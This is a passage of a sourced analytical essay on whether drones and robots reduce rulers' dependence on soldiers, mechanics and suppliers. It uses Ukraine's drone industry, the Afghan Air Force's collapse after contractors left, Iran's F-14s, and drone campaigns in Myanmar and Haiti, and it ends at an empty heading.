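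An earlier estimate was that 60,000 flights a day would need 30,000 pilots and crew. On the same assumptions, 25,000 flights a day need about 12,500 people. Factories may need more. A guess of five hours of Ukrainian labour per drone, including locally made parts, gives 45 million hours for 9 million drones a year, or the work of 22,500 people. At 25 drones per Russian casualty, each casualty would take 125 hours of factory work, or about three weeks of one worker's time.

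These workers are spread across many firms. Ukraine had about seven drone makers in 2022 and more than 500 in 2024. In ChinaTalk's *How Ukraine Scaled to Millions of Drones* (2026), Buchatskiy says that many of the people behind this growth came from software and consumer technology. With so many firms, no single owner or workforce could stop production by refusing to work. This makes Ukraine's army less vulnerable to any one company, but it also leaves a worker who objects to how the army uses his drones with very little leverage.

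The central government has gained more control over how brigades pay for drones. In 2023, cities where military units were registered could give those units between 10 and 100% of the income tax they collected, and brigades used the money to buy drones directly from manufacturers. Volunteers and city councils bought more. A mayor could therefore help arm a brigade without asking the defence ministry. Around the end of that year, the government took the tax revenue back. Other channels survived, but brigade commanders lost an important source of weapons that their superiors didn't control.

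Ukraine still has a large army despite its drones. Zelensky said in January 2025 that its armed forces had 880,000 people. In a country of about 30 million, that is a military participation ratio of almost 3%, excluding factory workers, compared with 0.2% in Britain. A drone army may not always need so many people, since Ukraine is fighting an enemy with a much larger population. But the country with the most experience of fighting with drones still has to persuade or force hundreds of thousands of people to serve.

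### Terminal guidance

Pilots tend to lose the drone's video feed just before the strike, because jammers often sit close to whatever they protect, and trees and buildings block the radio signal as the drone dives. Terminal guidance is meant for these last few hundred metres. Once the pilot has marked a target on the screen, a computer on the drone tracks it by comparing each camera image with the one before, and steers towards it even after the link has failed.

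In a 2025 study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Kateryna Bondar reported that autonomous navigation raised drones' success rate from 10–20% to 70–80%. If that held everywhere, an army would need about a fifth as many drones for the same number of hits, so a million drones that would have lasted 40 days could last 200. Suppliers of finished drones would then have less leverage, although each drone would need another imported computer.

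The hit rate of four in five probably doesn't hold everywhere. The manufacturers and the units that use the systems are best placed to measure hit rates, but both have reasons to report good results. The software can lose a vehicle behind smoke or branches, follow the wrong object or steer into a decoy. It also can't fix a flat battery or a charge that fails to explode. Ukraine's plan to double production would be odd if most of its drones already hit their targets at that rate.

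Drones can also avoid jamming by trailing a thin optical fibre, sometimes more than 20 km long, that carries the pilot's commands and the video. Radio jammers can't interrupt this link, so the pilot keeps control until impact. But Ukraine doesn't make the fibre, and manufacturers told RBC-Ukraine that the arms industry and new data centres had pushed up world prices.

A fibre shortage can weaken human control, because an army that can't get enough has a stronger reason to let software finish the attack. An operator using a cable can still stop the attack if he sees a child beside the vehicle, which he can't do once a drone has lost its radio link. A supplier who cuts off fibre to restrain an army may therefore push it towards weapons that are harder to call off.

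### Claims that drones choose their own targets

The phone-guided drone that Azhnyuk described to Smith has more autonomy than a drone with only terminal guidance. If it works as he says, it is an autonomous weapon, because the software chooses what to hit in the place the soldier has chosen.

Similar claims go back several years. In 2023 the Ukrainian company Saker told *New Scientist* that its drones had attacked without a human operator on a small scale. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence said that a Russian drone called the V2U could search for and select targets by itself, using a Chinese-made computer with an American Nvidia processor. Neither source was neutral, since Saker was selling a product and the intelligence service was describing an enemy's weapon. Wreckage can show that a drone has the hardware to recognise a tank, but not how often it attacks without a person's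 approval or picks the wrong target.

Most likely, some drones on both sides have chosen their own targets, but people still choose nearly all targets. Fedorov's plans support this. One of his goals, announced in September 2026, is to carry out a first joint operation of robots and drones linked by algorithms within a year, according to Haber.ba's *Ukrajina pokreće “Vojsku robota”* (2026). He had run Ukraine's drone programme for years, so he is unlikely to have called this a first if his army had already done it.

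The battlefield also makes the task easier. Most civilians have fled the front line, so software that attacks any vehicle on a certain road will usually hit a military one. In a city it would mostly hit buses and delivery vans. A ruler who wants to kill anyone who breaks a curfew may need little more than this crude targeting. But to remove the organisers of a protest and leave everyone else unharmed, he would need machines that can tell people apart, and nothing in Ukraine shows that they can do so reliably.

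### Ground robots

Ukraine's ground robots mostly deliver supplies and ammunition and evacuate the wounded. The defence ministry counted more than 7,000 missions in January 2026. FPV drones have made these trips so dangerous for drivers that a slow tracked robot is often the better choice. The ministry approved 50 new models in 2026 by June, compared with 60 in all of 2025.

Some ground robots carry weapons. *War's next tech leap* (Mukhina, 2026) shows one with a machine gun, which its operator controls with a tablet, sometimes from a dugout hundreds of metres away. In December 2024 a Ukrainian brigade reported an attack north of Kharkiv that used only ground robots and drones. In July 2025 another brigade said that Russian soldiers had surrendered to its robots, which then led them to Ukrainian lines. The same brigade later said that one robot with a machine gun had held a position for 45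 days, with servicing about every two days. These are the units' own accounts of their successes, and they don't publish a list of their robots' failures.

Zelensky dismissed Fedorov as defence minister in July 2026, which led to weeks of protests. On 26 September, Fedorov announced a private initiative called the Army of Robots. He wants a humanoid robot to kill an enemy soldier within six months. Within 12 months he wants a successful assault on an enemy position without infantry, according to Indian Express' *Sacked Ukranian defence minister launches ‘Army of Robots’ initiative*. Brigades had already claimed assaults without infantry, so he presumably means a more ambitious one. His presentation included a video of robots fighting in trenches, but it was AI-generated and shows only what he hopes to achieve.

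The humanoids are planned for more modest jobs than the video shows, including loading machine guns, changing batteries and placing sensors near the front. Today's robots depend on people nearby for these small tasks, so humanoids that could do them would replace some of the technicians as well as the infantry. The army would also have more complex machines to repair.

The initiative also raises a question about control, because a popular politician who helps to design an army's machines has influence over it that voters never gave him. Fedorov called for elections in August, within weeks of losing his post, and he now hopes to supply the army from outside the government. He has not said which organisation runs the Army of Robots. Nothing suggests that he wants to misuse it, and Ukraine's army would still decide what to buy.

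### Who occupies the land

Critics of the dominance argument often say that machines can destroy an army but only people can occupy land. Ukraine's experience mostly supports them so far. Even after assaults that used only ground robots, soldiers had to go in and secure the position. According to the narration of Fedorov's own video, people enter each position once the robots have cleared it. In an afternoon, the same soldier can search a cellar, clear a jammed door, guard prisoners and notice that a resident is lying.

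Firsov says that Russian assault groups could number in the dozens early in the war but now often consist of a few people, because Ukrainian drones see and attack anything larger. Along much of the front, neither side fully occupies the ground between the armies, and drones make it deadly for both. Drones can therefore keep an enemy out of an area where an army has no soldiers. The robot that reportedly held its position for 45 days did much the same with a machine gun.

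This matters more for a government facing an uprising than for an invader. An invader needs people on the ground to take over hostile towns. The government already has police stations, tax offices and residents who go to work, and it may only need to keep crowds out of a few squares. Drones could probably do that now, if their operators were willing to kill. Clearing the flats around those squares would still take people willing to go door to door.

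## Maintenance: the Afghan Air Force after its contractors left

Mechanics could have faster leverage over an army than parts suppliers, because an army can stockpile enough parts to last for months but can't store up repairs in advance. The best recent test is the Afghan Air Force, which lost most of its skilled maintainers within a few weeks in 2021, in the middle of a war. Its aircraft had human pilots, but a robot helicopter would need the same work on its engines and rotors.

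### Who repaired the aircraft

The United States spent more than $8.5 billion on Afghanistan's air forces in the decade after 2010. It bought aircraft, trained pilots and paid private contractors for most of the repairs. The table's maintenance shares, mostly for March 2020, come from *Afghan Air Forces* (2022), an audit by the Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR), the office that monitored American spending there. The aircraft numbers, for 30 June 2021, come from Defense Daily's *Demilitarization of 73 Aircraft in Kabul May Have Involved 8 Types*.

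| Aircraft | Usable aircraft | Maintenance by Afghans |
|---|---|---|
| Mi-17, a Russian transport helicopter | 32 | 95% |
| C-208, a light transport plane, and AC-208, its armed version | 33 | 40% |
| MD-530, a light attack helicopter | 43 | 30% or less |
| A-29, a light attack plane | 23 | 30% or less |
| C-130, a large transport plane | 3 | 30% or less |
| UH-60 Black Hawk, an American transport helicopter | 33 | None |

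If every aircraft needed the same amount of work, Afghans did at most 39% of the maintenance. *US Set Up Afghans for Failure*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, similarly puts their share at around 40% in 2020. The Mi-17 was the only type they could maintain almost by themselves, and it made up less than a fifth of the fleet.

The air force had far fewer trained maintainers than its staffing figures suggested. In May 2020 it had filled 745 of its 770 aircraft maintainer posts, but the American-led training programmes had produced only 151 maintainers. In September 2019 it listed 152 people as Black Hawk mechanics, although contractors did all the work on Black Hawks. American advisers told SIGAR that the air force had given some people maintenance posts only so that they could receive the pay.

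### From the Mi-17 to the Black Hawk

Afghans had flown the Mi-17 helicopter since Soviet times, and the Pentagon was still buying it for them from a Russian state agency in 2013. According to SIGAR's *Afghan Air Force* (2019), the number fit to fly missions then fell from 86 to 35 by November 2018. Battle damage and overuse were partly to blame, and American sanctions on Russia stopped the Pentagon from buying more Mi-17s or spare parts.

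The Pentagon decided to replace the Mi-17s with 159 refurbished Black Hawks, though it accepted that the Mi-17 flew higher and carried more people. Consultants had found the Black Hawk the most cost-effective option, since a used airframe cost only $1.32 million and the US Army already had a reliable supply of parts. Defense One (2022) reports that members of Congress also pushed for the American helicopter, which made the Afghans more reliant on contractors.

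By November 2018 Black Hawks had been flying missions for six months, but there was still no course to teach Afghans to maintain them. The air forces needed about 835 maintainers. Advisers told SIGAR that it takes five to seven years to train a fully qualified helicopter mechanic. Recruits also needed about nine months of English before they could start, because the manuals couldn't be translated into Dari for cost and legal reasons, and many recruits couldn't read their own language. The advisers expected Afghans to begin basic work on the Black Hawk in September 2025. The Fiscal Times' *Collapse in Afghanistan ‘Inevitable’ Without US Support* cites an American estimate that Afghan forces couldn't manage without the contractors before 2030.

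The Pentagon expected contractor maintenance for the Black Hawks to cost more than $2.8 billion from 2019 to 2023. This averages $560 million a year, or about $3.5 million a year for each of the 159 helicopters, over two and a half times the price of the airframe. The actual cost per helicopter would have been higher, because the Army did not plan to deliver the last ones until 2023. Pentagon policy barred American contractors from bases that neither American nor allied forces controlled, yet the plan put six Black Hawks at one such base, Shindand in the west.

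If it had kept the Mi-17, Afghanistan would still have depended on Russia for parts and on the United States to pay for them. But a country with its own mechanics can strip one helicopter to repair another, so losing a supplier hurts it gradually. The Mi-17 fleet shrank by 59% over about four years of heavy fighting, while the Black Hawks' readiness halved in about a month.

### Warnings and readiness in 2021

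In February 2020 the United States promised the Taliban that it would withdraw its troops and contractors within 14 months if they met certain conditions. SIGAR sent its audit to the Pentagon in January 2021, warning that the air forces might lose support they needed and asking for a finished plan to replace that support. The audit was secret for a year. When it came out, Gannon described it in *Watchdog warned of Afghan air force collapse ahead of U.S. pullout* as a prediction of collapse, which is stronger than the audit's wording.

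In early 2021, another American watchdog wrote that without contractors "no airframe can be sustained as combat effective for more than a few months", according to Stars and Stripes' *Afghan air force won’t be combat effective 'within months' if advisers leave*.

The contractors left in May and June, according to Air University's *What Happened to the Afghan Air Force*. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Watchdog* reports that the share of Black Hawks ready to fly fell from 77% in April and May to 39% in June. Readiness fell for five of the seven aircraft types, including the AC-208, which dropped from 93% to 63%. If the percentages apply to the 33 Black Hawks in the table, about 25 were ready in April and May and about 13 in June.

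Sami Sadat, a former Afghan general, later said that 60% of the Black Hawks were grounded within months and that neither government had a plan to restore them. The June figure supports his first claim, but the second is a little unfair. *After US Withdrawal, Can Afghan Air Force Keep Planes Flying?* (2021) reports that 25 helicopters were abroad for repair at the end of June and that American officials were setting up a parts depot in a third country. Still, a helicopter that broke down at a besieged base couldn't fly abroad for repair.

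As some aircraft broke down, commanders flew the others harder. By summer every type was flying at least 25% past its recommended maintenance interval, according to Janes (2021). The army relied on these aircraft because it couldn't move supplies fast enough by road. SIGAR's *Why the Afghan Security Forces Collapsed* (2023) reports that ground units complained of running short of ammunition, food and water.

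### Other causes of the collapse

It is hard to say how much of the fall in readiness was due to the missing mechanics. The Special Inspector General blamed both the withdrawal and the Taliban offensive, since more flying means more breakdowns, even with a full staff. A comparison of two aircraft types suggests that the mechanics mattered. Afghans did none of the maintenance on the Black Hawk, and its readiness fell by half. They did 40% of it on the AC-208, and its readiness fell by a third. But two types are too few to prove much, and they do different jobs.

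The government also had problems that better maintenance would not have solved. The Taliban captured 50 of 370 districts between the start of May and 22 June, according to a United Nations count cited in SIGAR's *Report to the United States Congress* (2021). MalaysiaNow (2021) reports that assassins had killed at least seven pilots away from their bases, in what Afghan officials called a Taliban campaign. Many soldiers threw down their weapons, according to Task & Purpose, and some airmen flew their aircraft to Tajikistan. SIGAR's final report (2026) lists American alliances with corrupt and abusive strongmen among the causes of the wider failure.

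Losing the contractors probably hastened the collapse, but it doesn't explain why airmen with working aircraft left the country. Autonomous aircraft would have had no pilots who could leave or whom the Taliban could murder at home. But an autonomous Black Hawk would still have needed the mechanics who were missing.

The contractors left because the American government withdrew them, not because they refused to work. It had agreed to do so in a deal with the Taliban, who were fighting the government whose aircraft the contractors repaired. The American government therefore held the leverage over Afghan air power, and Afghan citizens had no say in how it was used.

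### Iran's F-14s

Iran also lost its American technicians, but it kept its aircraft flying. Before the revolution of 1979 it had received 79 F-14 Tomcats, which were among the most complicated fighters in the world. The Americans then left and Washington cut off the supply of parts. Iran still flew the F-14 throughout its war with Iraq from 1980 to 1988, and it had some in service in the 2020s, after the US Navy had retired its own in 2006.

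Iranian technicians stripped some aircraft to repair others and learned to make many parts themselves. Smugglers supplied more parts, and the US government shredded many of its retired F-14s to stop this. Estimates of how many Iranian F-14s could fly vary widely. If 20 of the 79 could still fly after 40 years, as is plausible, the number that could fly halved about every 20 years.

Iran's advantages over Afghanistan included oil money, a repair industry and technicians whom Americans had trained before the revolution. Beginners in Afghanistan's programme got 600 hours of maintenance training, compared with around 900 in the courses it was modelled on. Iran could also save its fighters for important missions, whereas the Afghan government needed its helicopters every day to supply cut-off garrisons.

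Foreign mechanics therefore have most leverage over a ruler who hasn't had time to train his own. A ruler who does train his own comes to depend on them instead, which can also be dangerous, as it was in Iran. In February 1979 air force technicians at a base in Tehran mutinied in support of the revolution, and the fighting there helped to bring down the monarchy. But they had leverage because they took up rifles, and refusing to service the Shah's aircraft would have worked far more slowly.

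### The people behind a robot unit

Ground robots also have engines, tracks and sensors that break. In *Automation Does Not Lead to Leaner Land Forces*, Watling (2024) argues that armies that buy ground robots will need about as many people as before, and that those people will need rarer skills. Watling studies land warfare at RUSI and has watched trials of these machines in Britain and the United States.

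One of Watling's examples is a machine-gun platoon of robots, with two people overseeing all its shooting. An ordinary platoon can keep its guns working with some help from the battalion's armourer, but this one would need mechanics for its tracks and power packs and other specialists for its sensors, radios and software. The robots are too heavy to lift, so the battalion would also need a towing vehicle, with its own crew and maintenance. Towing would be a regular job, since Watling has seen autonomous vehicles drive into soft ground and get stuck. The battalion would also need people to keep watch while others slept. Most of the soldiers who used to fire the guns would move into support jobs.

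Watling gives no headcount for the platoon, so this is an informed guess. His figures for drones are firmer. In June 2022 he travelled with a Ukrainian unit that needed eight people in the field to fly one autonomous reconnaissance drone. The Reaper, a large American drone, has a crew of two, but by the 2010s keeping one on patrol and analysing what it collected could take as many as 150 people. Automation has since reduced that number.

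Even if the total number of people stays the same, a ruler gains from the change because fewer of them can refuse to fire. Any gunner in the old platoon could refuse, but in the new one only the two overseers could, while everyone else could only refuse to carry out repairs. The Ukrainian robot that reportedly held a position for 45 days needed servicing about every two days, so its mechanics could probably have stopped it within a week. That would matter in a siege, but it wouldn't prevent a robot from firing on a crowd before its next service.

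### Smaller crews at sea

The US Navy has already tried to replace sailors with automation on the littoral combat ship, a small, fast warship designed for a core crew of only 40. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, studied the first long deployment of one of these ships in *Littoral Combat Ship* (2014). The sailors slept about six hours a day, against a Navy standard of eight, even though the Navy had added ten people to the core crew.

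The same office's *Navy Force Structure* (2017) examined the wider fleet. Between 2003 and 2012 the Navy cut crews on many ships, partly because it expected technology and better working methods to reduce the work. The Navy spent less on sailors, but maintenance costs and repair backlogs grew, and it later restored some of the crew. Navy officials blamed both smaller crews and longer deployments, so the cuts may explain only part of the increase.

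Shipyards and contractors took over some of the work that sailors no longer did at sea. A contractor who doesn't want to do the work can usually resign, while a sailor who refuses an order can face a court martial. A navy that automates its ships may therefore need fewer people on board but rely more on people it can't command.

### Barriers a dictator could remove

*Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study, groups the obstacles to autonomous drones under eight headings: technical problems, culture, bureaucracy, politics, industry, testing, integration and oversight. Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, found that each uncrewed system still needs at least one human pilot, and often a whole crew. The best object-recognition models that fit on an edge device perform roughly 30% worse than the laboratory versions.

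Money alone hasn't solved these problems. In 2023 the Pentagon launched Replicator, a programme to deliver thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. By the deadline it had delivered only hundreds. Most were Switchblades, drones that cost about $100,000 each and had struggled in Ukraine. Officials who worked on the programme blamed bureaucracy, and Steckler adds that American industry could not build enough drones.

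A dictator could ignore several of the eight barriers by skipping tests, dismissing lawyers and overruling generals who preferred helicopters, but the resulting drones might not work. Steckler thinks a total war would similarly remove most of the barriers for the United States but leave some of the technical, industrial and integration problems. Integration is the closest to Watling's argument, because an army that adopts many autonomous drones has to reorganise its units, training and supply lines around them.

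### Drones that nobody repairs

Armies use most of the machines in these examples many times. A small attack drone flies only once, so nobody has to repair it afterwards, and it is so cheap that replacing a faulty one is often easier than mending it. The work therefore shifts from mechanics to factories. If each drone takes five hours of labour, as guessed earlier, the 835 people Afghanistan needed to maintain its Black Hawks could build about 330,000 a year.

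A ruler needs mechanics to keep working for as long as the machines are in use, but factory workers and parts suppliers lose most of their leverage once the ruler has a stockpile of drones.

A ruler may not need a large company to design his drones, either. SpektreWorks, which makes a copy of Iran's Shahed drone for the American military, may have as few as 15 employees. It won its contract in summer 2025, and its drone was flying in combat less than a year later. Fifteen people can't have made all the parts, but a ruler could probably find a loyal design team of that size.

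Even disposable drones need some upkeep, since their batteries deteriorate in storage. But unarmed protesters rarely jam drones' radio signals, so a government that used drones against them could do without technicians constantly changing the radios and software, as they do in Ukraine.

The dependence argument fits helicopters, warships, armed ground robots and large drones such as the Reaper, because their owners must keep repairing them. It fits best when the mechanics are foreigners or contractors and the fighting lasts for months. The dominance argument fits a stockpile of small attack drones, especially when a government wants to use them for a few days or weeks against people who can't shoot back.

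A ruler with such a stockpile could terrorise a city without many mechanics. To govern it for years, he would need machines that could patrol streets and guard prisoners day after day. He would still need people to repair them, unless other robots could do it, as Forethought's scenario assumes.

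## Myanmar and Haiti: drones used by rebels and by a weak government

Myanmar's rebels had no aircraft in 2021, and Haiti's government had too few police in 2025 to enter much of its capital. Both turned to cheap armed drones. Pilots steer nearly all of these drones by remote control, so the two conflicts provide evidence about the effects of cheap air strikes, but little about autonomous weapons. *The war from the sky* (2025), a study by ACLED, which records political violence worldwide, does describe attack drones in Myanmar's army that hover, identify targets and then strike. However, it does not specify whether a pilot or software chooses the target.

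### How Myanmar's rebels got an air force

Myanmar's army overthrew an elected government in February 2021 and killed more than 500 people while crushing the protests that followed. Many of the protesters then formed local armed groups, generally known as People's Defence Forces, which often worked with ethnic armies that had fought the state for decades. The army they faced had 350,000 people, jets, artillery and thousands of fortified positions, according to Arnold (2026) in *How Myanmar's War Became the World's Second Biggest Drone Fight*. The new groups had few rifles and sometimes almost no ammunition.

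The Myanmar rebels' first reported drone attack came in December 2021, in the Sagaing region. They bought farm drones and smaller camera drones on retail websites, carried them over the Chinese and Thai borders and reassembled them using 3D printers. A farm drone can carry a mortar round over a hilltop base and drop it, so fighters could attack positions they could not reach with rifles and roadside bombs. They posted videos of the attacks online, which attracted donations and imitators.

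By July 2025 ACLED had recorded more than 2,100 drone strikes by resistance groups in over 600 places. The true number is far higher, because ACLED counts all strikes on one place in one day as a single event and records strikes during a firefight as part of the battle.

### The offensive of October 2023

On 27 October 2023 three ethnic armies attacked bases of Myanmar's military in northern Shan State, near the Chinese border. The three groups had mostly kept to ceasefires since the coup, and spent months buying drones in bulk from Chinese shops. Arnold estimates that they dropped more than 20,000 bombs during the campaign, which they called Operation 1027. That is nearly ten times the number of strikes ACLED recorded for all resistance groups in three and a half years. ACLED quotes a soldier who retreated from one battle and remembered the bombs falling "one batch after another like rain".

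Other groups joined in, and the resistance took nearly a hundred towns in the first eight months of 2024. In Kayah State, fighters used drones to capture the town of Shadaw without a firefight or any casualties. By the end of the year, the resistance held more than 40% of the country and the army had stable control of only 21%, according to a BBC estimate that Arnold cites. Neither side securely held the rest.

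The rebels' gains had other causes besides drones. The army was exhausted after nearly three years of fighting on many fronts. The three ethnic armies coordinated their attacks well and used captured artillery against the next base. Infantry still had to overrun each base after the bombing. Many observers also think China tolerated the offensive at first because it wanted to shut down the online scam centres that the army's local allies protected along the Chinese border.

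### The army's recovery

Myanmar's army had used drones since 2014, mainly small numbers of large Chinese models for reconnaissance. Its generals had jets and saw little use for farm drones. After its defeats in Shan State, the army copied the rebels and bought 2,000 to 3,000 farm drones from China in mid-2024. That July it set up a Directorate of Drone Warfare, which receives Chinese and Russian help.

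The army also put better jammers in almost all its major bases. These can block four radio channels up to a kilometre away, and most rebel drones have only three, so their pilots have no clear channel to switch to. One small group in Sagaing lost seven drones to jamming and went back to fighting on the ground. Jammers don't stop infantry, though, and during the siege of Falam rebels captured the army's last base there with small arms while its jammers were on.

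By mid-2025, ACLED had recorded more than 570 drone strikes by Myanmar's army. They killed at least 191 people, including at least 158 civilians (83%). The civilian share for all the army's drone strikes is probably lower, because the count leaves out strikes during battles, where more of the dead would be fighters. Even so, the army plainly attacks civilians on purpose. ACLED's *State repression increases under the Myanmar military's new leadership* (2026) lists weddings, religious festivals, schools and hospitals among the army's targets.

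The rebels have lost their lead in drone use. *Junta Drone Strikes Continue to Rise Across Myanmar* (Myanmar Peace Monitor, 2026) counted 55 drone strikes up to 25 February 2026, of which the army carried out 40 and the People's Defence Forces 12. Rebel drones can still be effective. In April 2026, two small groups in the south attacked a column of about 100 soldiers for eight hours, and the soldiers withdrew to a nearby town the next day, according to Fenix Insight (2026).

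The army's soldiers now also fly paramotors, which are cheap paragliders with an engine, and drop bombs from them. These attacks rose from two in 2024 to 353 in 2025, according to The Guardian's *How paragliding soldiers carrying bombs rain destruction on Myanmar's villages* (2026), and there were more than 100 in the first five months of 2026. The army uses paramotors mostly where the rebels can't shoot back. It still has men willing to bomb villages from the air, and paramotors let them do so without expensive jets and fuel.

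Myanmar's army was very short of infantry. Soldiers deserted in large numbers and few people wanted to join, so the government began conscription in February 2024 and used more than 70,000 conscripts in its 2025 offensives. ACLED's *Ahead of elections, Myanmar's military capitalizes on foreign support* found that abductions linked to conscription rose by 26% that year, while air and drone strikes rose by about 30%. The army still needed to kidnap recruits because drones could not replace soldiers.

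Using conscripts, drones and aircraft, the army had recaptured several important towns and reopened some highways by August 2025, but it had not retaken most of the towns it lost in 2024 or large areas of countryside. It was still trying to retake them in 2026. Min Aung Hlaing, who led the coup, became president that April after partial elections, and the army's new commander began sending two to five jets at a time against single targets. ACLED recorded fewer strikes as a result, but each killed more civilians.

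Myanmar's government relies more on surveillance than on drones in the cities it controls. It finds opponents by linking AI-enabled cameras to identity records and biometric data, and by its own figures it detained more than 20,000 people for online posts between 2024 and May 2026. This surveillance is the clearest use of AI in the conflict, but the government still needs people to make the arrests.

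### Chinese pressure on both sides

Both sides bought their drones from China, so the Chinese government could choose which of them to cut off. It stayed fairly neutral after the coup. But by August 2024 rebels were threatening Mandalay, the second-largest city, and the government feared for China's investments, which include oil and gas pipelines to the Indian Ocean. In September the junta asked China to keep drone parts from the resistance, and China tightened border controls that November. Meanwhile, it helped the army buy drones and make bombs for them.

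A farm drone that cost rebels about $3,000 in 2023 cost around $6,250 by 2025. ACLED blames the increase on the weak currency, inflation and China's decision to close some border crossings, so it is hard to say how much of it China caused.

China also pressed other ethnic armies along its border to stop supplying the resistance with ammunition, which may have done as much damage as its pressure over drones. In January 2025 the Kokang army, one of the three behind Operation 1027, signed a ceasefire brokered by China. That April, as a result of Chinese diplomacy, it returned Lashio, the largest city it had taken, to Myanmar's military.

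China has used its leverage far more forcefully in Myanmar than in Ukraine, where its export controls raised costs but both armies kept buying parts. The rebels in Myanmar are easier to pressure because they are not a state and can't openly buy weapons from foreign governments, and many of them depend on a border that China can close. Their drones are cheap enough for a village to buy, but the low price doesn't help much if traders can't bring them in.

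The rebels have some leverage over China in return. In 2024 the Kachin Independence Army, another ethnic force, captured a major rare earth mining area. Myanmar provided 57% of China's rare earth imports that year and is an important source of dysprosium and terbium, two metals that help magnets work at high temperatures. China partly replaced the lost supply with rare earths from elsewhere in Myanmar. Still, by mid-2025 the Kachin had resisted China's pressure to sign a ceasefire.

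### Why Haiti hired drone operators

Gangs forced out Haiti's prime minister in early 2024 and held around 90% of the capital, Port-au-Prince, by mid-2025. The national police had roughly 13,000 officers on paper for nearly 12 million people. A Kenyan-led mission was supposed to bring 2,500 reinforcements but never exceeded about 40% of that number, according to The Straits Times' *US officials see closer ties with Trump ally Prince's security firm* (2026). Its replacement, the Gang Suppression Force, aims for 5,500 troops and had not fully deployed by November 2026.

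The new prime minister, Alix Didier Fils-Aimé, wanted a force he could use sooner. He created a task force outside the normal oversight of the police and hired Vectus Global, a company run by Erik Prince, who founded the private military firm Blackwater. Strikes began on 1 March 2025. The task force flies small quadcopters packed with explosives at its targets and also shoots from helicopters. One of the drones exploded by accident at a police base in August 2025 and killed two officers, according to Reuters' *Hundreds killed in Haiti drone strikes, including 60 civilians* (2026).

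Vectus planned to send about 200 people from the United States, Europe and El Salvador, including snipers and specialists in intelligence and communications. TRT Español's *Empresa de Erik Prince, fundador de Blackwater, firma acuerdo* reports that Prince described a ten-year agreement, but bne IntelliNews' *Haiti security forces killed over 1,200 people with drones in ten months* describes a one-year contract. Prince also said that Vectus would later help to tax goods arriving from the Dominican Republic. If that goes ahead, the company will help to run the government's weapons and collect part of its income, and a future prime minister may find the company very hard to dismiss.

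### Who the drones killed

Human Rights Watch counted 1,243 people killed in 141 drone operations in Haiti between 1 March 2025 and 21 January 2026, or about nine per operation, in figures reprinted in Small Wars Journal's *Third Generation Gangs Strategic Note No. 61* (2026). Sixty of the dead, including 17 children, reportedly didn't belong to criminal groups. The UN human rights office also found 60 such deaths over almost the same period, 13 of them children.

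Sixty out of 1,243 is about 5%, which seems low for explosions in crowded slums. The gangs control these areas, so investigators have trouble finding out who the dead were, and they may count someone who was threatened into running errands for a gang as a member. A UN spokeswoman said in Diario Libre's *ONU documenta 4,595 muertos por violencia de bandas en Haití* (2026) that almost half of gang members are children, many of whom have no other way to survive. In December 2026 relatives and gang members told Il Post for *La campagna con i droni esplosivi contro le gang di Haiti* (2026) that the campaign had killed hundreds of civilians. Gang members have a reason to exaggerate, but the relatives' accounts deserve investigation.

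Death counts differ even for the best-known strike. On 20 September 2025 a drone exploded outside a recreation centre in the Simon Pelé neighbourhood, where a gang leader was giving presents to children. Human Rights Watch found that it killed nine children and one other bystander, according to Common Dreams' *Rep. Castro Urges Oversight of Erik Prince's 'Drone War' in Haiti* (2026). The UN human rights office described four children killed while playing in the street, and Doctors Without Borders counted three children among 13 dead. Having a person fly the drone did not prevent the children's deaths, because the pilot either failed to see them or saw them and went ahead.

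BINUH, the UN's political office in Haiti, publishes casualty figures every quarter. The 2025 figures below come from its *Gang violence in Haiti continues to spread beyond the capital* and *Quarterly Report on the Human Rights Situation in Haiti* (2026). The 2026 figures come from Small Wars Journal, BINUH's *Haiti* (2026) and a summary in Africa Global Village's *Haiti*. Casualties in the third column include the dead and the injured.

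| Quarter | People killed in all violence | Share of casualties in security operations | Bystanders killed or injured by drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | 1,251 | 61% | At least 39 |
| October–December 2025 | 1,523 | 62% | 32, including helicopter fire |
| January–March 2026 | 1,642 | Over 69% | 69 |
| April–June 2026 | 1,408 | Over 40% | 9 |
| July–September 2026 | 1,167 | Over 50% | 14 |

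Colonel Justin Gorkowski, an American military adviser, told Congress in July 2026 that the strikes were becoming more discriminating. The drop after March fits his claim, but fewer strikes could also explain it. BINUH's figures don't include the number of strikes the task force carried out each quarter.

Ground operations were worse for bystanders than attacks from the air. In the last quarter of 2025, bystanders made up 147 of the 789 people killed or injured on the ground, or 19%. Subtracting the ground figures from BINUH's totals leaves 590 people hit from the air, of whom 32, or 5%, were bystanders. Part of this gap may be an error, since it is harder to establish who died where no police officer has entered. But rifles are dangerous in a crowded slum, and ground operations would not necessarily have spared more people.

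In the first quarter of 2026, the security forces killed 1,149 people in these operations and lost one police officer. Such low losses remove one reason for a government to hold back, because it rarely has to bury its own men or persuade their colleagues to go in again.

### Streets won and lost

The drones helped to contain the gangs. By late 2025 BINUH found the gangs largely confined to the parts of the capital they already held, although the authorities had not fully regained those areas. Gang leaders had to keep moving and found it harder to attack in daylight. Prince told CNN that the police had been losing a truck a week to ambushes until his men arrived (Paton Walsh and Hu, 2026, *Inside Erik Prince's secretive operation taking on Haiti's gangs*). Many Haitians welcomed the strikes after years of gang atrocities, and without them the gangs might have taken the rest of the city.

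Prince also said in 2025 that he could free the main roads and territory in about a year. He would consider the work a success when people could drive from Port-au-Prince to the northern port of Cap-Haïtien without gangs stopping them. A year later, they still could not. By March 2026 the task force had not killed or captured any major gang leader, according to a study by the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime. The leaders had dug shelters, fortified buildings and surrounded themselves with civilians.

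Security forces drove gangs out of neighbourhoods such as Bel Air and La Saline early in 2026, but by September the gangs were returning. Violence also spread to rural areas, and gangs fought one another for territory in the capital. Between April and June those clashes alone killed 463 people in Cité Soleil and the nearby plain. In November the UN spokeswoman said the gangs had grown stronger and gained members since foreign troops arrived.

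Prince told CNN that "wars are won by taking significant numbers of enemy manpower off the battlefield". This is a poor plan against gangs that can force more boys to join, especially if no police remain to protect families that refuse. Haiti still needed soldiers on the ground after more than 2,000 drone strikes. Al Momento's *ONU* (2026) reports that more than 2,000 Salvadoran soldiers joined the operations in the autumn of 2026, after four of their comrades disappeared in an ambush.

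### Who has answered for the strikes

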